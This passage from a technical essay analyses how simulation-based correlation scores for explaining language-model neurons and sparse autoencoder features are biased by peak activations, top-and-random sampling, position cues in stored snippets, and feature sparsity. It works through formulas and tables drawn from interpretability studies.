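The simulated result is therefore evidence against Spearman correlation with arbitrary tie-breaking. Spearman correlation would have passed that test if tied values had shared a rank. Sharing ranks would not have helped on real neurons whose activations are rarely equal, because the limit in the formula above also applies to yes-or-no labels there, with the two lists swapped.

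### Whether the strongest activations deserve this weight

The strongest activations often have the clearest meaning, as in the Arabic-script feature of Bricken and colleagues. Spearman correlation with shared ranks would heavily penalise the explanation "Arabic script" for missing weak activations that may be little more than noise. Oikarinen and Weng cite a related finding from vision models by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) that people often understand a neuron's highest activations but soon struggle to make sense of more of its range.

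Squaring the activations is also reasonable if the question is how much of the model's internal state a feature accounts for. In a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of that state, an activation of 50 adds a vector fifty times as long as an activation of 1. The squared length, the kind of quantity the training loss measures, is 2,500 times as large. The effect on the model's output may not grow in the same way.

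But a score that mostly reflects the peak can favour an incomplete explanation. In the notes to its scoring tool, a thin wrapper around OpenAI's code, Neuronpedia gives several examples where the highest-scoring explanation is good but should probably rank below others that also cover the context around weaker activations. Bills and colleagues warn that high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on texts unlike those used for the test. Even if the test includes texts on which the unit fires only weakly, they may have little influence on the score.

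Oikarinen and Weng looked for evidence of what the weaker activations do in ResNet-50, an image classifier, treating each of its channels as a neuron. For each neuron, they set the activation to zero and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image in the ImageNet validation set. They then sorted the images by the neuron's original activation and calculated how much of its total effect came from the images with the highest activations. If every image mattered equally, the top 10 percent would account for 10 percent of the effect.

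| Images with the highest activations | Share of the effect, all layers | Share of the effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.52% | 2.01% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

An image in the top 0.2 percent by activation had, on average, more than seven times the effect of a typical image, but there were so few of these images that more than 98 percent of the effect came from the rest. In the 640-token example, by contrast, the strongest token is 0.16 percent of the data and accounts for 86 percent of the variation.

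The weaker activations could also have a different meaning. One neuron in the last group of layers responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Methods that used only the top images produced descriptions of snow that left out the dog-like animals.

These percentages come from vision models and do not carry over to sparse features. The half of the images with the lowest activations still produced 22.5 percent of the effect, so these neurons must be active on a large part of the data. Setting a sparse feature to zero changes nothing on tokens where it is already zero, so a feature that fires on 0.010 percent of tokens has its entire effect on those tokens. A comparable experiment would have to sort only the active tokens to show how the effect is divided between weak and strong activations. The vision calculation also adds up the absolute size of each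 change, so small improvements and losses on thousands of images accumulate instead of cancelling out, which tends to raise the share of the weaker activations.

Oikarinen and Weng still used correlation as one of their scores, computed over all 10,000 test images. Their explanations combine several weighted concepts, such as snowmobiles, skis and dogs, to cover the whole range of a neuron's activations. On ResNet-50, the better version of their method reached an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best of the existing methods, which give each neuron a single description. Part of the advantage came from using closely related models to write and score the explanations, but with a less closely related simulator, the scores were still 0.30 and 0.17.

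These fuller explanations could get higher correlation scores because the neurons' activations were spread over many images. In the 640-token example, also predicting the fifteen weak activations perfectly would raise the score only from 0.997 to 1.

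## Choosing the texts: strongest passages and random passages

A simulation score also depends on which texts it is computed on. Researchers use two kinds of evaluation set. A random-only set contains excerpts drawn at random from a large body of text. A top-and-random set combines some of the excerpts that activate the unit most strongly with some random ones. Paulo and colleagues describe the top-and-random set as the standard in the literature.

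The random-only set is the more natural test because it resembles the text the subject model normally processes. Cunningham and colleagues agree that random excerpts would be preferable if the sample were large enough, but their samples were small, so they used the top-and-random set for their main results.

### Rare firing and the price of simulation

Cunningham and colleagues scored each feature on ten fragments of 64 tokens, or 640 tokens. The "stop" feature fires on 0.010 percent of tokens, so 640 random tokens would contain 0.064 firings on average. If the firings are spread evenly through the text, about fifteen out of sixteen such sets would contain none, and their correlation would be undefined.

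Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues had the same problem with neurons, and they give a second reason for adding the strongest excerpts. Many neurons are polysemantic, and the top-and-random score was meant to show how well the method might work if someone solved polysemanticity. This reason is weaker for sparse features, which are supposed to have one meaning each.

How rarely a unit fires depends on the text. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text, in pieces of 256 tokens, through an autoencoder with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15 percent of the features in a layer never fired, and 30 percent fired no more than 200 times. With the Pile, a text collection closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1 percent never fired and 15 percent fired fewer than 200 times.

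Larger random samples would contain more firings, but simulation was expensive. Bills and colleagues themselves called their procedure "quite compute intensive". In July 2024, EleutherAI compared simulation with detection and fuzzing, two yes-or-no tasks in which a model judges whether a passage activates the unit or whether the marked tokens are the active ones. For five examples, the costs were:

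| | Simulation | Detection or fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | about 24,000 | 725 |
| Price per million features, GPT-4o mini | $4,700 | $125 |
| Price per million features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $96,000 | $2,540 |

The prices correspond to a single request with five examples per feature. (EleutherAI's tables disagree about the length of the simulator's output, 74 tokens in one and 1,598 in the other. The prices assume the longer output, and the shorter one would bring $96,000 down to roughly $70,000.)

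Scoring one feature on 1,000 random texts would cost about $19 at the Claude price in the table. If each text had 64 tokens, the "stop" feature would fire about six times across all 1,000.

Simulation has since become much cheaper. In a preprint of October 2026, Chen estimates that the commercial model Jev could score a dictionary of 24,576 features, with 640 tokens for each, for about $46, assuming that Jev only chooses between two levels of activation. At that rate, a hundred times as much text per feature would cost about $4,600, so price is a weaker reason to avoid large random samples than it was in 2023.

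### The bias from oversampling

Paulo and colleagues say that oversampling the excerpts with the strongest activations introduces bias, and that researchers accept this because it reduces variance and takes little compute. Almost every set of excerpts then contains some large activations, so the score depends less on whether a small sample happens to include them.

The bias can be large. Suppose a simulator predicts every firing of the "stop" feature correctly, but also predicts a firing on one in every thousand silent tokens. For simplicity, suppose every firing, real or predicted, has an activation of 10. A million tokens of ordinary text would contain 100 real firings and about 1,000 false alarms, so the correlation would be 0.30.

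Suppose a top-and-random set has 640 tokens and the feature fires on five of them. More than half of such sets would contain no false alarms, giving a score of 1. One false alarm would lower the score to 0.91. The simulator and explanation are unchanged, but the set has so few tokens where the feature is silent that false alarms rarely appear.

In principle, one could correct for this by weighting each excerpt by how much text it represents. Cunningham and colleagues drew their excerpts from 50,000 fragments, so five random fragments would represent nearly all of them, and each would count about 10,000 times. A single false positive in one of the five could then determine the score, which would bring back the variance that the strongest excerpts were supposed to reduce.

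Cunningham and colleagues checked their results on random-only sets, following Bills and colleagues. Both groups found much lower scores there than on top-and-random sets. Cunningham and colleagues still found that their features scored higher than the alternatives they tested, especially in early layers. They suspect that this comparison understates the advantage, because their features fire less often in a given fragment than the alternatives do.

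### How the protocols differ

Even scores from sets that mix strong and weaker passages are not always comparable:

| Protocol | Excerpts shown to the explainer | Excerpts used for scoring | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | From the 20 strongest of 50,000 | Five strongest, five random | Pearson |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Five of the 20 strongest of 50,000 | Five other strong ones, five random ones on which the activation varies | Pearson |
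| Bricken and colleagues | 49 from different levels of activation | A mix with many strong passages | Spearman |

For a sparse feature, the condition that the activation varies rules out most fragments, because it excludes every one on which the feature doesn't fire. For the "stop" feature, about 320 of the 50,000 fragments would qualify, and all five "random" fragments would come from those. The simulator would never be tested on a fragment where the feature is inactive throughout. That makes the test easier in one respect, since an explanation that is too broad has fewer chances to cause false alarms.

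Cunningham and colleagues also skipped any feature whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the fragments. The fragments contain 3.2 million tokens, so this rule removes every feature that fires on less than about 0.0006 percent of them. Average scores for a dictionary therefore leave out its rarest features.

There are also several ways to decide which excerpts are strongest. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an Alignment Forum post that describes almost the same protocol, ranks excerpts by their average activation. This places an excerpt with ten activations of 2 above an equally long excerpt with a single activation of 10, while ranking by peak activation would reverse the order. The post also reports separate correlations for the strong and random excerpts, which shows whether a simulator does well on both.

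The excerpts shown to the explainer matter too. EleutherAI, the source of the figure of 49 for Bricken and colleagues, tested several ways of choosing excerpts on GPT-2 features. Explanations based only on the strongest examples did worse in detection and fuzzing than explanations based on examples from the whole range. EleutherAI notes that this is expected because its test examples also came from the whole range. By the same logic, a test made up largely of the strongest excerpts favours explanations written from such excerpts. But Paulo and colleagues found that sampling evenly from all levels of activation could make explanations too broad to be meaningful.

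### Finding the right text and finding the right token

In a top-and-random set, a simulator can earn part of its score just by telling the strong texts from the others. To calculate how much, write $\bar{a}_j$ for the average true activation in text $j$, and split each token's distance from the overall average into two parts:

$$a_{jt} - \bar{a} = (a_{jt} - \bar{a}_j) + (\bar{a}_j - \bar{a})$$

The left bracket compares the token with the rest of its text, and the right bracket compares the text with the whole set. Within each text, the left brackets add up to zero. When we square the distances and add them up, the products of the two brackets therefore cancel, and the total variation is the variation within texts plus the variation between texts. If text $j$ has $n_j$ tokens, the share that lies between texts is

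$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_j n_j (\bar{a}_j - \bar{a})^2}{\sum_{j,t} (a_{jt} - \bar{a})^2}$$

The simulator's predictions can be split in the same way. Write $\eta_s^2$ for the share of their variation that lies between texts. Chen shows that the pooled correlation is then

$$r = r_w \sqrt{1 - \eta^2}\,\sqrt{1 - \eta_s^2} + r_b\, \eta\, \eta_s$$

where $r_w$ is the correlation between the within-text deviations and $r_b$ is the correlation between the text averages, weighted by text length. The left term is the within-text part of the score and the right term is the between-text part.

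If a predictor assigns the same value to every token of a text, then $\eta_s = 1$ and the within-text part is zero. Its score is $r_b\,\eta$, which can't exceed $\eta$ and equals $\eta$ if the predictor assigns each text's true average to every token of that text.

For example, take two texts with activations 0, 8, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0. The overall average is 1 and the text averages are 2 and 0. The squared distances add up to 56, of which 8 lies between the texts, so $\eta = \sqrt{8/56} \approx 0.378$. Different predictions get the following scores:

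| Predictions for the active text | Predictions for the silent text | Within-text part | Between-text part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.655 | 0 | 0.655 |
| 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.286 | 0.143 | −0.143 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 1.000 |

Predicting the right text without singling out a token scores 0.378, but singling out the wrong token in that text scores −0.143, so a vague prediction can be safer than a precise one.

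Adding 1 to every prediction for the active text changes 0, 1, 0, 0 to 1, 2, 1, 1. If the predictions for the silent text stay at 0, 1, 0, 0, the score rises from 0.655 to 0.714, although the predictor is no better at finding the active token. The within-text part of the score falls because more of the variation in the predictions is now between the texts. The correlation $r_w$ stays at about 0.71, so it better measures whether a simulator finds the right tokens.

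The value of knowing only the text depends on how the unit fires. Suppose that all texts have the same length and half of them are silent, and that the unit fires at a constant strength on a share $f$ of the tokens in each of the others. Then

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{f}{2 - f}}$$

With one firing in each active text of 64 tokens, $\eta$ is 0.089, and with ten firings it is 0.29. A simulator therefore gains more from identifying the active texts when a unit fires throughout a passage than when it fires on a single token.

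### Text-level knowledge in OpenAI's data

Chen applied this split to 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL from the data that OpenAI released with the original method. For each neuron, the release contains GPT-4's explanation, the scoring texts, the true activations and GPT-4's predictions. The average scores were:

| Predictor | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Each text's true average activation on all its tokens | 0.288 |
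| 1 on every token of the first five texts, 0 elsewhere | 0.227 |
| GPT-4's published simulator | 0.160 |

The top row shows the highest score a predictor can reach if it makes the same prediction for every token in a text. The row uses the true activations, so its method can't be applied to new text. On average, its score was well above that of GPT-4, which predicted each token's activation separately.

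The rule in the middle row can pick out each neuron's five strongest texts without using the activations, the explanation or the words of the texts, because OpenAI's files list those five first. It beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen thought of this rule only after looking at the data, which usually makes a result look better than it would in a fresh test. But in 398 of the 400 neurons, all five texts listed first ranked above every later one.

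GPT-4 was never given the order of the texts, so it could not have used this rule. The comparison shows how much of the score a predictor can get without any information about individual tokens, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 got its 0.160 that way. GPT-4's average correlation within texts, $r_w$, was 0.143, which is low but suggests that it had some success finding the right tokens.

A simulator can also recognise strong texts for a good reason. If the explanation is "legal terms", it should predict higher activations in a court ruling than in a recipe. But an explanation that gives only the general topic might separate these texts just as well, even if the neuron fires only on the names of judges. Chen recommends that researchers report the within-text part beside the pooled score. (The same 400 neurons also allow a comparison between GPT-4 and other simulators, in which the between-text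 part turns out to be important.)

### The position of the peak

The way researchers cut an excerpt can also reveal where the unit fires. For many features of GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia stores short snippets, typically twenty where the feature fires and five where it doesn't. Each active snippet is a window of 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is usually on the ninth token.

Chen examined the snippets of 500 randomly chosen features. In 91.3 percent of the active snippets, the centre token had the highest activation. A predictor that outputs 1 on the centre token and 0 elsewhere reached an average correlation of 0.732 without using the explanation or the text.

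Such a high score is what one would expect from the shape of the data. Let $\pi$ be the share of tokens that are in the centre of a snippet, and let $\kappa$ be the standard deviation of the activations on those tokens divided by their average. If the feature never fires anywhere else, the centre-only predictor scores

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \pi}{1 - \pi + \kappa^2}}$$

With 17 tokens per snippet, $\pi$ is 1/17. If the activation is equally strong in the twenty active snippets and zero in the other five, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.89. Real features score lower because their peaks vary in strength and they also fire on neighbouring tokens. In a smaller sample of 50 features, on average the centre token accounted for 68 percent of a feature's total activation.

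Real simulators did worse than this predictor. Jev, which read the explanations, scored 0.478 on 49 of those 50 features, whereas the centre-only predictor averaged 0.723 on all 50 without any information about the features. Jev's score would look respectable beside many published results.

Neuronpedia stored the snippets for fuzzing, where the marked tokens can give away the answer in additional ways. The position cue is also not universal:

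- Neuronpedia's newer runs for a Gemma model use windows of 127 tokens with the peak anywhere, and the centre-only predictor scores 0.003.
- EleutherAI's tool delphi leaves its windows uncentred by default. When Chen switched centring on, a predictor that always chose the same position scored 0.466. (The setting is easy to get wrong, because the option that appears to centre the windows does the opposite.)
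- SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, centres its windows of 21 tokens but uses them for detection, which asks about the whole window and not about single tokens.
- In OpenAI's data for the 400 neurons, a predictor that chooses the centre of each text scores 0.004.

### Windows cut at random offsets

To remove the position cue, Chen built new evaluation texts for 49 of the GPT-2 small features. For each feature, he took five places where it fired in a collection of web pages and cut a 64-token window around each one, with the peak at a random position. He then added five random windows. Also unlike in a top-and-random set, the active windows did not have to be among the feature's strongest.

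On these windows, the centre-only predictor scored 0.003. The best single position for all features scored 0.015, even though Chen chose it after seeing the results. Choosing the best position separately for each feature gave 0.171, but this requires the true activations and fits chance patterns in ten windows. The text-level cue remained, because some windows were still chosen to contain firings and others were random. Knowing each window's average activation gave a score of 0.166.

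Chen tried a simpler repair, joining four of the stored snippets into one longer passage and measuring the activations again. This failed because the peaks were still in the middle of each snippet. A predictor that knew where the four snippets began and ended scored 0.496, about the same as Jev's 0.476.

Recomputed activations can also be wrong if the text lacks the special marker that started the autoencoder's training texts. GPT-2 produces unusually large internal values at the first position of any text. Without the marker, the first real word is in that position, and in a typical case it receives 84 percent of the autoencoder's total activation. On the stored snippets, activations that Chen computed without the marker had a median correlation of only 0.082 with Neuronpedia's values, compared with 0.978 when the marker was included. A researcher who cuts new windows and omits the marker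 would be testing explanations against largely meaningless activations.

Jev scored 0.331 on the random-offset windows, compared with 0.013 when given another feature's explanation. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from within windows and 0.045 from between them, so Jev's score came mostly from finding the right tokens.

The small scorer that Chen had trained on Neuronpedia's snippets scored 0.526 on snippets of features it had not seen in training but 0.193 on the random-offset windows, a drop of 63 percent, compared with 31 percent for Jev. The position cue probably explains much of the difference. A simulator that reads one snippet at a time has little basis for favouring the middle token, but a model trained on thousands of centred snippets can learn to do so. The cue would also help explain why the scorer did so well on the snippets when it was trained without explanations.

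### Whether the ranking of features changes

Many researchers use simulation scores to compare features or explanations, and a cue that raised every score by the same amount would not affect those comparisons. Chen therefore tested whether the position cue changes the features' ranking, using Jev's scores for the same 49 features on both kinds of text.

The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331 on the random-offset windows, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. Losing the position cue may not be the only cause. The new windows were also longer, with 64 tokens instead of 17, and half of them were random, whereas only a fifth of the stored snippets were inactive. Length is an unlikely explanation, because Jev's score stayed at 0.476 on the joined passages, which averaged 74 tokens and kept the cue in a different form. This is only a partial check, though, and most of the joined passages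 contained garbled characters.

Before the analysis, Chen decided that the cue would count as harmful to the ranking if the scores on the stored snippets had a higher rank correlation with the centre-only predictor than with the scores on the new windows. The correlation was 0.512 with the centre-only predictor and 0.732 with the new scores. (Coincidentally, the centre-only predictor's average score on the 500 features was also 0.732.) Features that scored well on the stored snippets therefore tended to score well on the new windows too, and the test did not show that the cue reorders features.

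With a rank correlation of 0.732, the two orderings can still differ. Chen split each set in half to estimate how consistent its own ranking was, and got 0.925 for the stored snippets and 0.888 for the new windows. The rankings were therefore less consistent between the two sets than within either one, and the differences in length and composition could explain this as much as the position cue.

The test was also not very sensitive. It covered one simulator, one autoencoder and 49 features. Chen later applied the same rule to artificial scores made by mixing the position cue with the scores from the new windows in known proportions. The rule first detected harm when the cue made up 60 percent of the mixture, and detected it reliably only from 70 percent. The test would probably have missed a cue that moved some features up or down the ranking without dominating it.

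## Why sparse features break the estimate

A feature may fire on several percent of the tokens in a set of strong and random passages, but on only one token in ten thousand in ordinary text. This difference can decide which of two explanations gets the higher score. The effect is easiest to calculate for a feature that is either on or off.

### Treating a feature as on or off

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation of a sparse feature should work as a yes-or-no classifier, because a very simple predictor could account for most of the feature's variance. This predictor outputs the feature's average nonzero activation wherever it expects the feature to fire, and zero everywhere else. They compare this to how statisticians model data with a large excess of zeros, using a spike at zero and a separate distribution for the other values.

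The calculation that gave the centre-only predictor's score also gives the share of variance that this predictor captures. Write $p$ for the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and $\kappa$ for the standard deviation of the nonzero activations divided by their average. If the predictor always knows when the feature fires, it captures

$$\frac{1 - p}{1 - p + \kappa^2}$$

of the variance. For a sparse feature, $p$ is close to zero and the share is about $1/(1 + \kappa^2)$:

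| Spread of the nonzero activations ($\kappa$) | Share of variance captured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.89 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.45 |

So the argument holds only if the activations are sparse and the nonzero ones are fairly similar in size, with a spread below 1. In the earlier example with one activation of 50, four of 10 and fifteen of 1, the spread is about 2.1, and the on-or-off predictor captures only 18 percent.

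Paulo and colleagues argue for the claim but do not measure the share. They report that fuzzing agrees with simulation more closely than their other scores do, as one would expect if simulation mostly tests whether the right tokens are nonzero. However, Gao and colleagues noticed that a feature's activations often cluster around several values, especially in early layers. One of the densest features in their GPT-2 autoencoders reaches a value between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token of a text and much smaller values on later tokens, so recording only whether it is active would describe it poorly.

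The on-or-off model is still useful for comparing explanations, because variation in strength doesn't change their order if the firings each explanation misses are as strong on average as the ones it catches. In that case, the variation multiplies every explanation's correlation by the same factor below 1, shown in the right-hand column of the table.

### Correlation as a function of density

For an on-or-off feature, four quantities determine the correlation. Besides the share of active tokens $p$, they are the recall $R$, the false-positive rate $f$ (the share of silent tokens on which the simulator predicts a firing) and the share of all tokens on which it predicts a firing,

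$$q = pR + (1 - p)f$$

Code both lists as ones and zeros. Their averages are $p$ and $q$, and their variances are $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$. The product of the two values is 1 only on a correctly predicted firing, so the average product is $pR$. The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages:

$$pR - pq = p(1-p)(R - f)$$

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

$$r = (R - f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

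In these terms the precision is $P = pR/q$, and the same formula becomes

$$r = \sqrt{PR}\;\cdot\;\frac{1 - p/P}{\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}}$$

When firings and predicted firings are both rare, the denominator is close to 1. If the precision is also far above $p$, the precision of random guessing, the numerator is close to 1 too. The correlation is then almost exactly $\sqrt{PR}$, the geometric mean of precision and recall.

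The correlation of two yes-or-no lists is called the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), and *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) derives the same limit. The derivation keeps the numbers of correctly predicted firings, false alarms and missed firings fixed while the number of correctly predicted silences grows without bound. In real text, however, additional silent tokens also bring additional false alarms, so precision falls as the text gets longer relative to the number of firings.

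Gao and colleagues explained features with Neuron to Graph, a method that describes a feature as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. One explanation had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. If those values hold on ordinary text and the feature fires at a constant strength, the correlation would be $\sqrt{0.97 \times 0.56} \approx 0.74$. Another explanation, with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, would score about 0.05 under the same assumptions.

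### A broad and a narrow explanation change places

Compare two explanations of the same feature. As in the earlier example of oversampling, the broad one predicts every firing but also a firing on one silent token in a thousand, so $R = 1$ and $f = 0.001$. The narrow one covers only half of the firings and causes no false alarms, so $R = 0.5$ and $f = 0$. The simulator follows both perfectly. Their correlations depend on how many of the tokens in the evaluation set are active:

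| Active tokens in the set | Precision of the broad explanation | Broad explanation's score | Narrow explanation's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.01% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

When the feature fires on 5 percent of tokens, the broad explanation looks nearly perfect and the narrow one mediocre. When it fires on one token in ten thousand, the narrow explanation scores more than twice as high as the broad one. The recall and false-positive rate are the same in every row, and only the number of silent tokens per firing changes.

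The two explanations score equally when the share of active tokens, $p$, equals the broad explanation's false-positive rate, $f$. More generally, if the narrow explanation has recall $R_n$ and no false positives, the broad one scores higher as long as $p$ is above roughly $f R_n/(1 - R_n)$. A narrow explanation with a recall of 0.9 would score higher than this broad one once $p$ fell below about 0.9 percent.

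Someone who wants to find every text that might activate a feature could prefer the broad explanation to the narrow one, even with ten false alarms for each real firing. But they would not learn about those false alarms from a score computed on a set where 5 percent of tokens are active.

The reversal also depends on which firings the narrow explanation covers. If it covers the strongest ones, the broad explanation can lose its advantage, because correlation gives more weight to large activations. With a spread of 1 and a narrow explanation that covers half of the firings but 80 percent of the total activation, the scores at 5 percent are 0.79 for the narrow explanation and 0.69 for the broad one. The broad explanation therefore benefits most when a feature's weaker firings account for much of its total activation.

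Larger autoencoders make the problem worse because their features fire less often. In the autoencoders of Gao and colleagues, exactly $k$ features are active on each token, so the average density is $k$ divided by the number of features. With $k = 32$, the average feature fires on one token in 4,096 if there are 131,072 features, and on roughly one in 65,000 if there are about two million. On ordinary text, the broad explanation would score 0.44 at the higher density and 0.12 at the lower one, but on a set with 5 percent active tokens it would still score 0.99.

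Density varies widely around these averages. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of density is approximately normally distributed, so the typical feature fires less often than the average. A few features are hardly sparse at all. The two densest in their GPT-2 autoencoders respond to a token's position in the text and fire on about 40 and 35 percent of tokens. Even a small random sample contains plenty of firings for these features.

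### What a small random sample can measure

Random text has the right share of active tokens on average, but a sample of a few hundred tokens is too small to reflect that share reliably. The calculations below assume that one token in ten thousand is active and that each token is an independent draw.

As the "stop" feature showed, about 94 percent of random 640-token samples ($0.9999^{640}$) contain no firing at this density and so have no score. A sample needs about 30,000 tokens for a 95 percent chance of at least one firing, and one firing is not enough to estimate recall. A million tokens would contain about 100 firings, and an estimated recall of 0.5 would then have a standard error of 0.05.

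False alarms are more common than firings here, but a small sample can easily miss them too. If a set has ten texts of 64 tokens, its random half has 320 tokens. The chance that the broad explanation causes no false alarms in that half is $0.999^{320}$, or 73 percent. When it causes none, the explanation gets the same score as it would if its precision were perfect. EleutherAI similarly calls random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision".

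A much worse explanation could also produce no false positives on 320 silent tokens. With a false-positive rate of 0.93 percent, an explanation would have a 5 percent chance of doing so. Even if it predicted every firing, its precision on ordinary text would be about 0.01 and its correlation about 0.10. The result is therefore compatible with any correlation on ordinary text from 0.10 to 1.

Showing that an explanation with perfect recall has a precision of at least 0.5 requires showing that its false-alarm rate $f$ is no larger than the feature's density $p$. At 95 percent confidence, this takes about $3/p$ silent tokens without a false alarm, or 30,000 tokens for a density of one in ten thousand and three million for a density of one in a million.

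#### Samples that happen to contain a firing

Leaving out the features whose score is undefined on a random sample keeps only the samples in which their feature happened to fire, and these are no longer representative. A sample of 640 tokens with a single firing has an active share of 0.16 percent, about sixteen times the natural density.

The selection can cause the reversal again. In a set with exactly one firing, the broad explanation has a 53 percent chance of causing no false alarms and scoring 1. It scores 0.71 with one false alarm and 0.58 with two. Its average score over all such sets is 0.84, compared with a correlation of 0.30 on ordinary text.

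The narrow explanation catches the one firing half the time and then scores 1. Otherwise the simulator predicts zero everywhere, and the correlation is again undefined. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for yes-or-no predictions, notes that the geometric mean of precision and recall likewise requires at least one real and one predicted positive. If the researcher counts the missed firings as zero, as Bricken and colleagues did, the narrow explanation averages 0.50 and ranks below the broad one. If the researcher drops them, it averages 1 and ranks above the broad one.

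#### Firings that come in runs

Tokens in real text are not independent draws. A feature often fires on several neighbouring tokens. EleutherAI gives examples of a feature firing on every word of an idiom, such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home". False alarms can also cluster, because a text that contains a word once tends to contain it again.

Clustering doesn't affect the density formula, which uses only the overall shares of tokens. It does make small samples less informative. If firings come in runs, the same density produces fewer runs, and a sample is more likely to miss all of them. The following figures assume that runs are scattered at random and that the ends of a text can cut through them:

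| Tokens per run | No real firing in ten random texts | No false alarm in five random texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 92% |
| 16 | 99.5% | 98% |

With runs of four, the random half of the set would fail to reveal the broad explanation's false alarms more than nine times out of ten. A feature that responds to a topic or a language is an extreme case, because its firings may be concentrated in a small share of documents. For such features, the number of documents in the sample matters more than the number of tokens, and many short excerpts are better than a few long ones.

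#### Correcting for the oversampling

A correction for the sampling, such as the weighting described earlier, would stop oversampling from favouring broad explanations, as Oikarinen and colleagues also note.

With 320 random tokens, the correction changes the problem for the broad explanation but does not solve it. Even if the density is known and the strong half of the set correctly shows a recall of 1, the corrected score is 1 in the 73 percent of sets that have no false alarms. One false alarm makes the estimated false-positive rate 1/320, about three times the true rate, and the corrected score is then 0.18. Two false alarms give 0.13. The true value is 0.30, but no set of this size can produce a corrected score between 0.18 and 1.

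The correction would work with more random text. With 30,000 random tokens, the broad explanation would cause about 30 false alarms, give or take five or six, and the corrected score would usually fall between 0.27 and 0.35.

Gao and colleagues say they did not score English explanations for precision because of the cost. Estimating recall takes little compute because the researchers already know where a feature fires and can sample from those places. They used up to 16 random firings to build each Neuron to Graph explanation and another 16 to measure its recall. Estimating precision requires finding the places where the explanation predicts a firing, which can be anywhere in the text. A program can search a large collection of text for token patterns, but asking GPT-4 to rate every token in it would be extremely expensive.

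### Whether correlation favours recall

Both EleutherAI and Gao et al. describe simulation scoring as biased toward recall, while Oikarinen et al. find that Pearson correlation reliably penalizes broad explanations. Both statements are right because they concern different samples.

In the earlier hypothetical text with 100 occurrences of "stop", the explanation "stop" had a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1. If the text is long enough for these words to be rare, the explanation's correlation is about $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$. The explanation "stop after don't", with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, would score 0.77. Over the whole text, correlation ranks the narrower explanation far above the broader one. "Stop" can score highly only if the sample leaves out most of the 90 occurrences on which the unit doesn't activate.

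#### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

The evidence comes from the two tests that Spearman correlation failed. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of a concept's correct labels, and the extra-labels test adds an equal number of false labels to the full list. A measure passes if it scores the altered list lower than the original for more than 90 percent of units.

For an ideal on-or-off unit, the tests have simple equivalents:

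| Labels | Precision | Recall | Correlation when the concept is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half missing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Twice as many | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |

For a rare concept, extra labels and missing labels each lower the correlation by about 0.29, or 0.146 after Oikarinen and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1. In their simulations with 500,000 inputs, the rescaled score for a concept in one input in a thousand fell by 0.146 with extra labels and 0.147 with missing labels. The density formula also reproduces their results for common concepts, where the two drops differ. For a concept in 10 percent of inputs, the formula and the simulation both give drops of 0.156 and 0.167.

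On a complete sample of a rare concept, Pearson correlation falls equally for equal proportional losses of recall and precision. If it has a bias for common concepts, the bias is against extra labels, which lower the correlation slightly more than missing labels do.

Oikarinen and colleagues did not test this result on sparse-autoencoder features, so for densities as low as one in ten thousand the evidence comes from the formula and from simulated on-or-off units. Their tests on real language models used a sample of 204,800 tokens and the output neurons of two GPT-2 models. Each output neuron corresponds to one token that the model can predict, and they chose the 500 most common tokens to have enough positive examples.

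The extra-labels test is also mild, because doubling the number of labels always gives a precision of 0.5, however rare the concept is. A broad explanation of a sparse feature can have much lower precision, such as 0.1 for "stop", which has nine false alarms for each real firing.

#### The same tests on top-and-random samples

Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on samples of 50 inputs. They drew 25 from the top 0.2 percent by activation and 25 at random from the whole dataset. On simulated units, correlation still passed the missing-labels test at every frequency. In the extra-labels test, it failed more and more often as the concept became rarer:

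| Share of inputs with the concept | Score fell, all inputs | Score fell, top-and-random | Chance of an extra label among 25 random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 22.6% | 22.2% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

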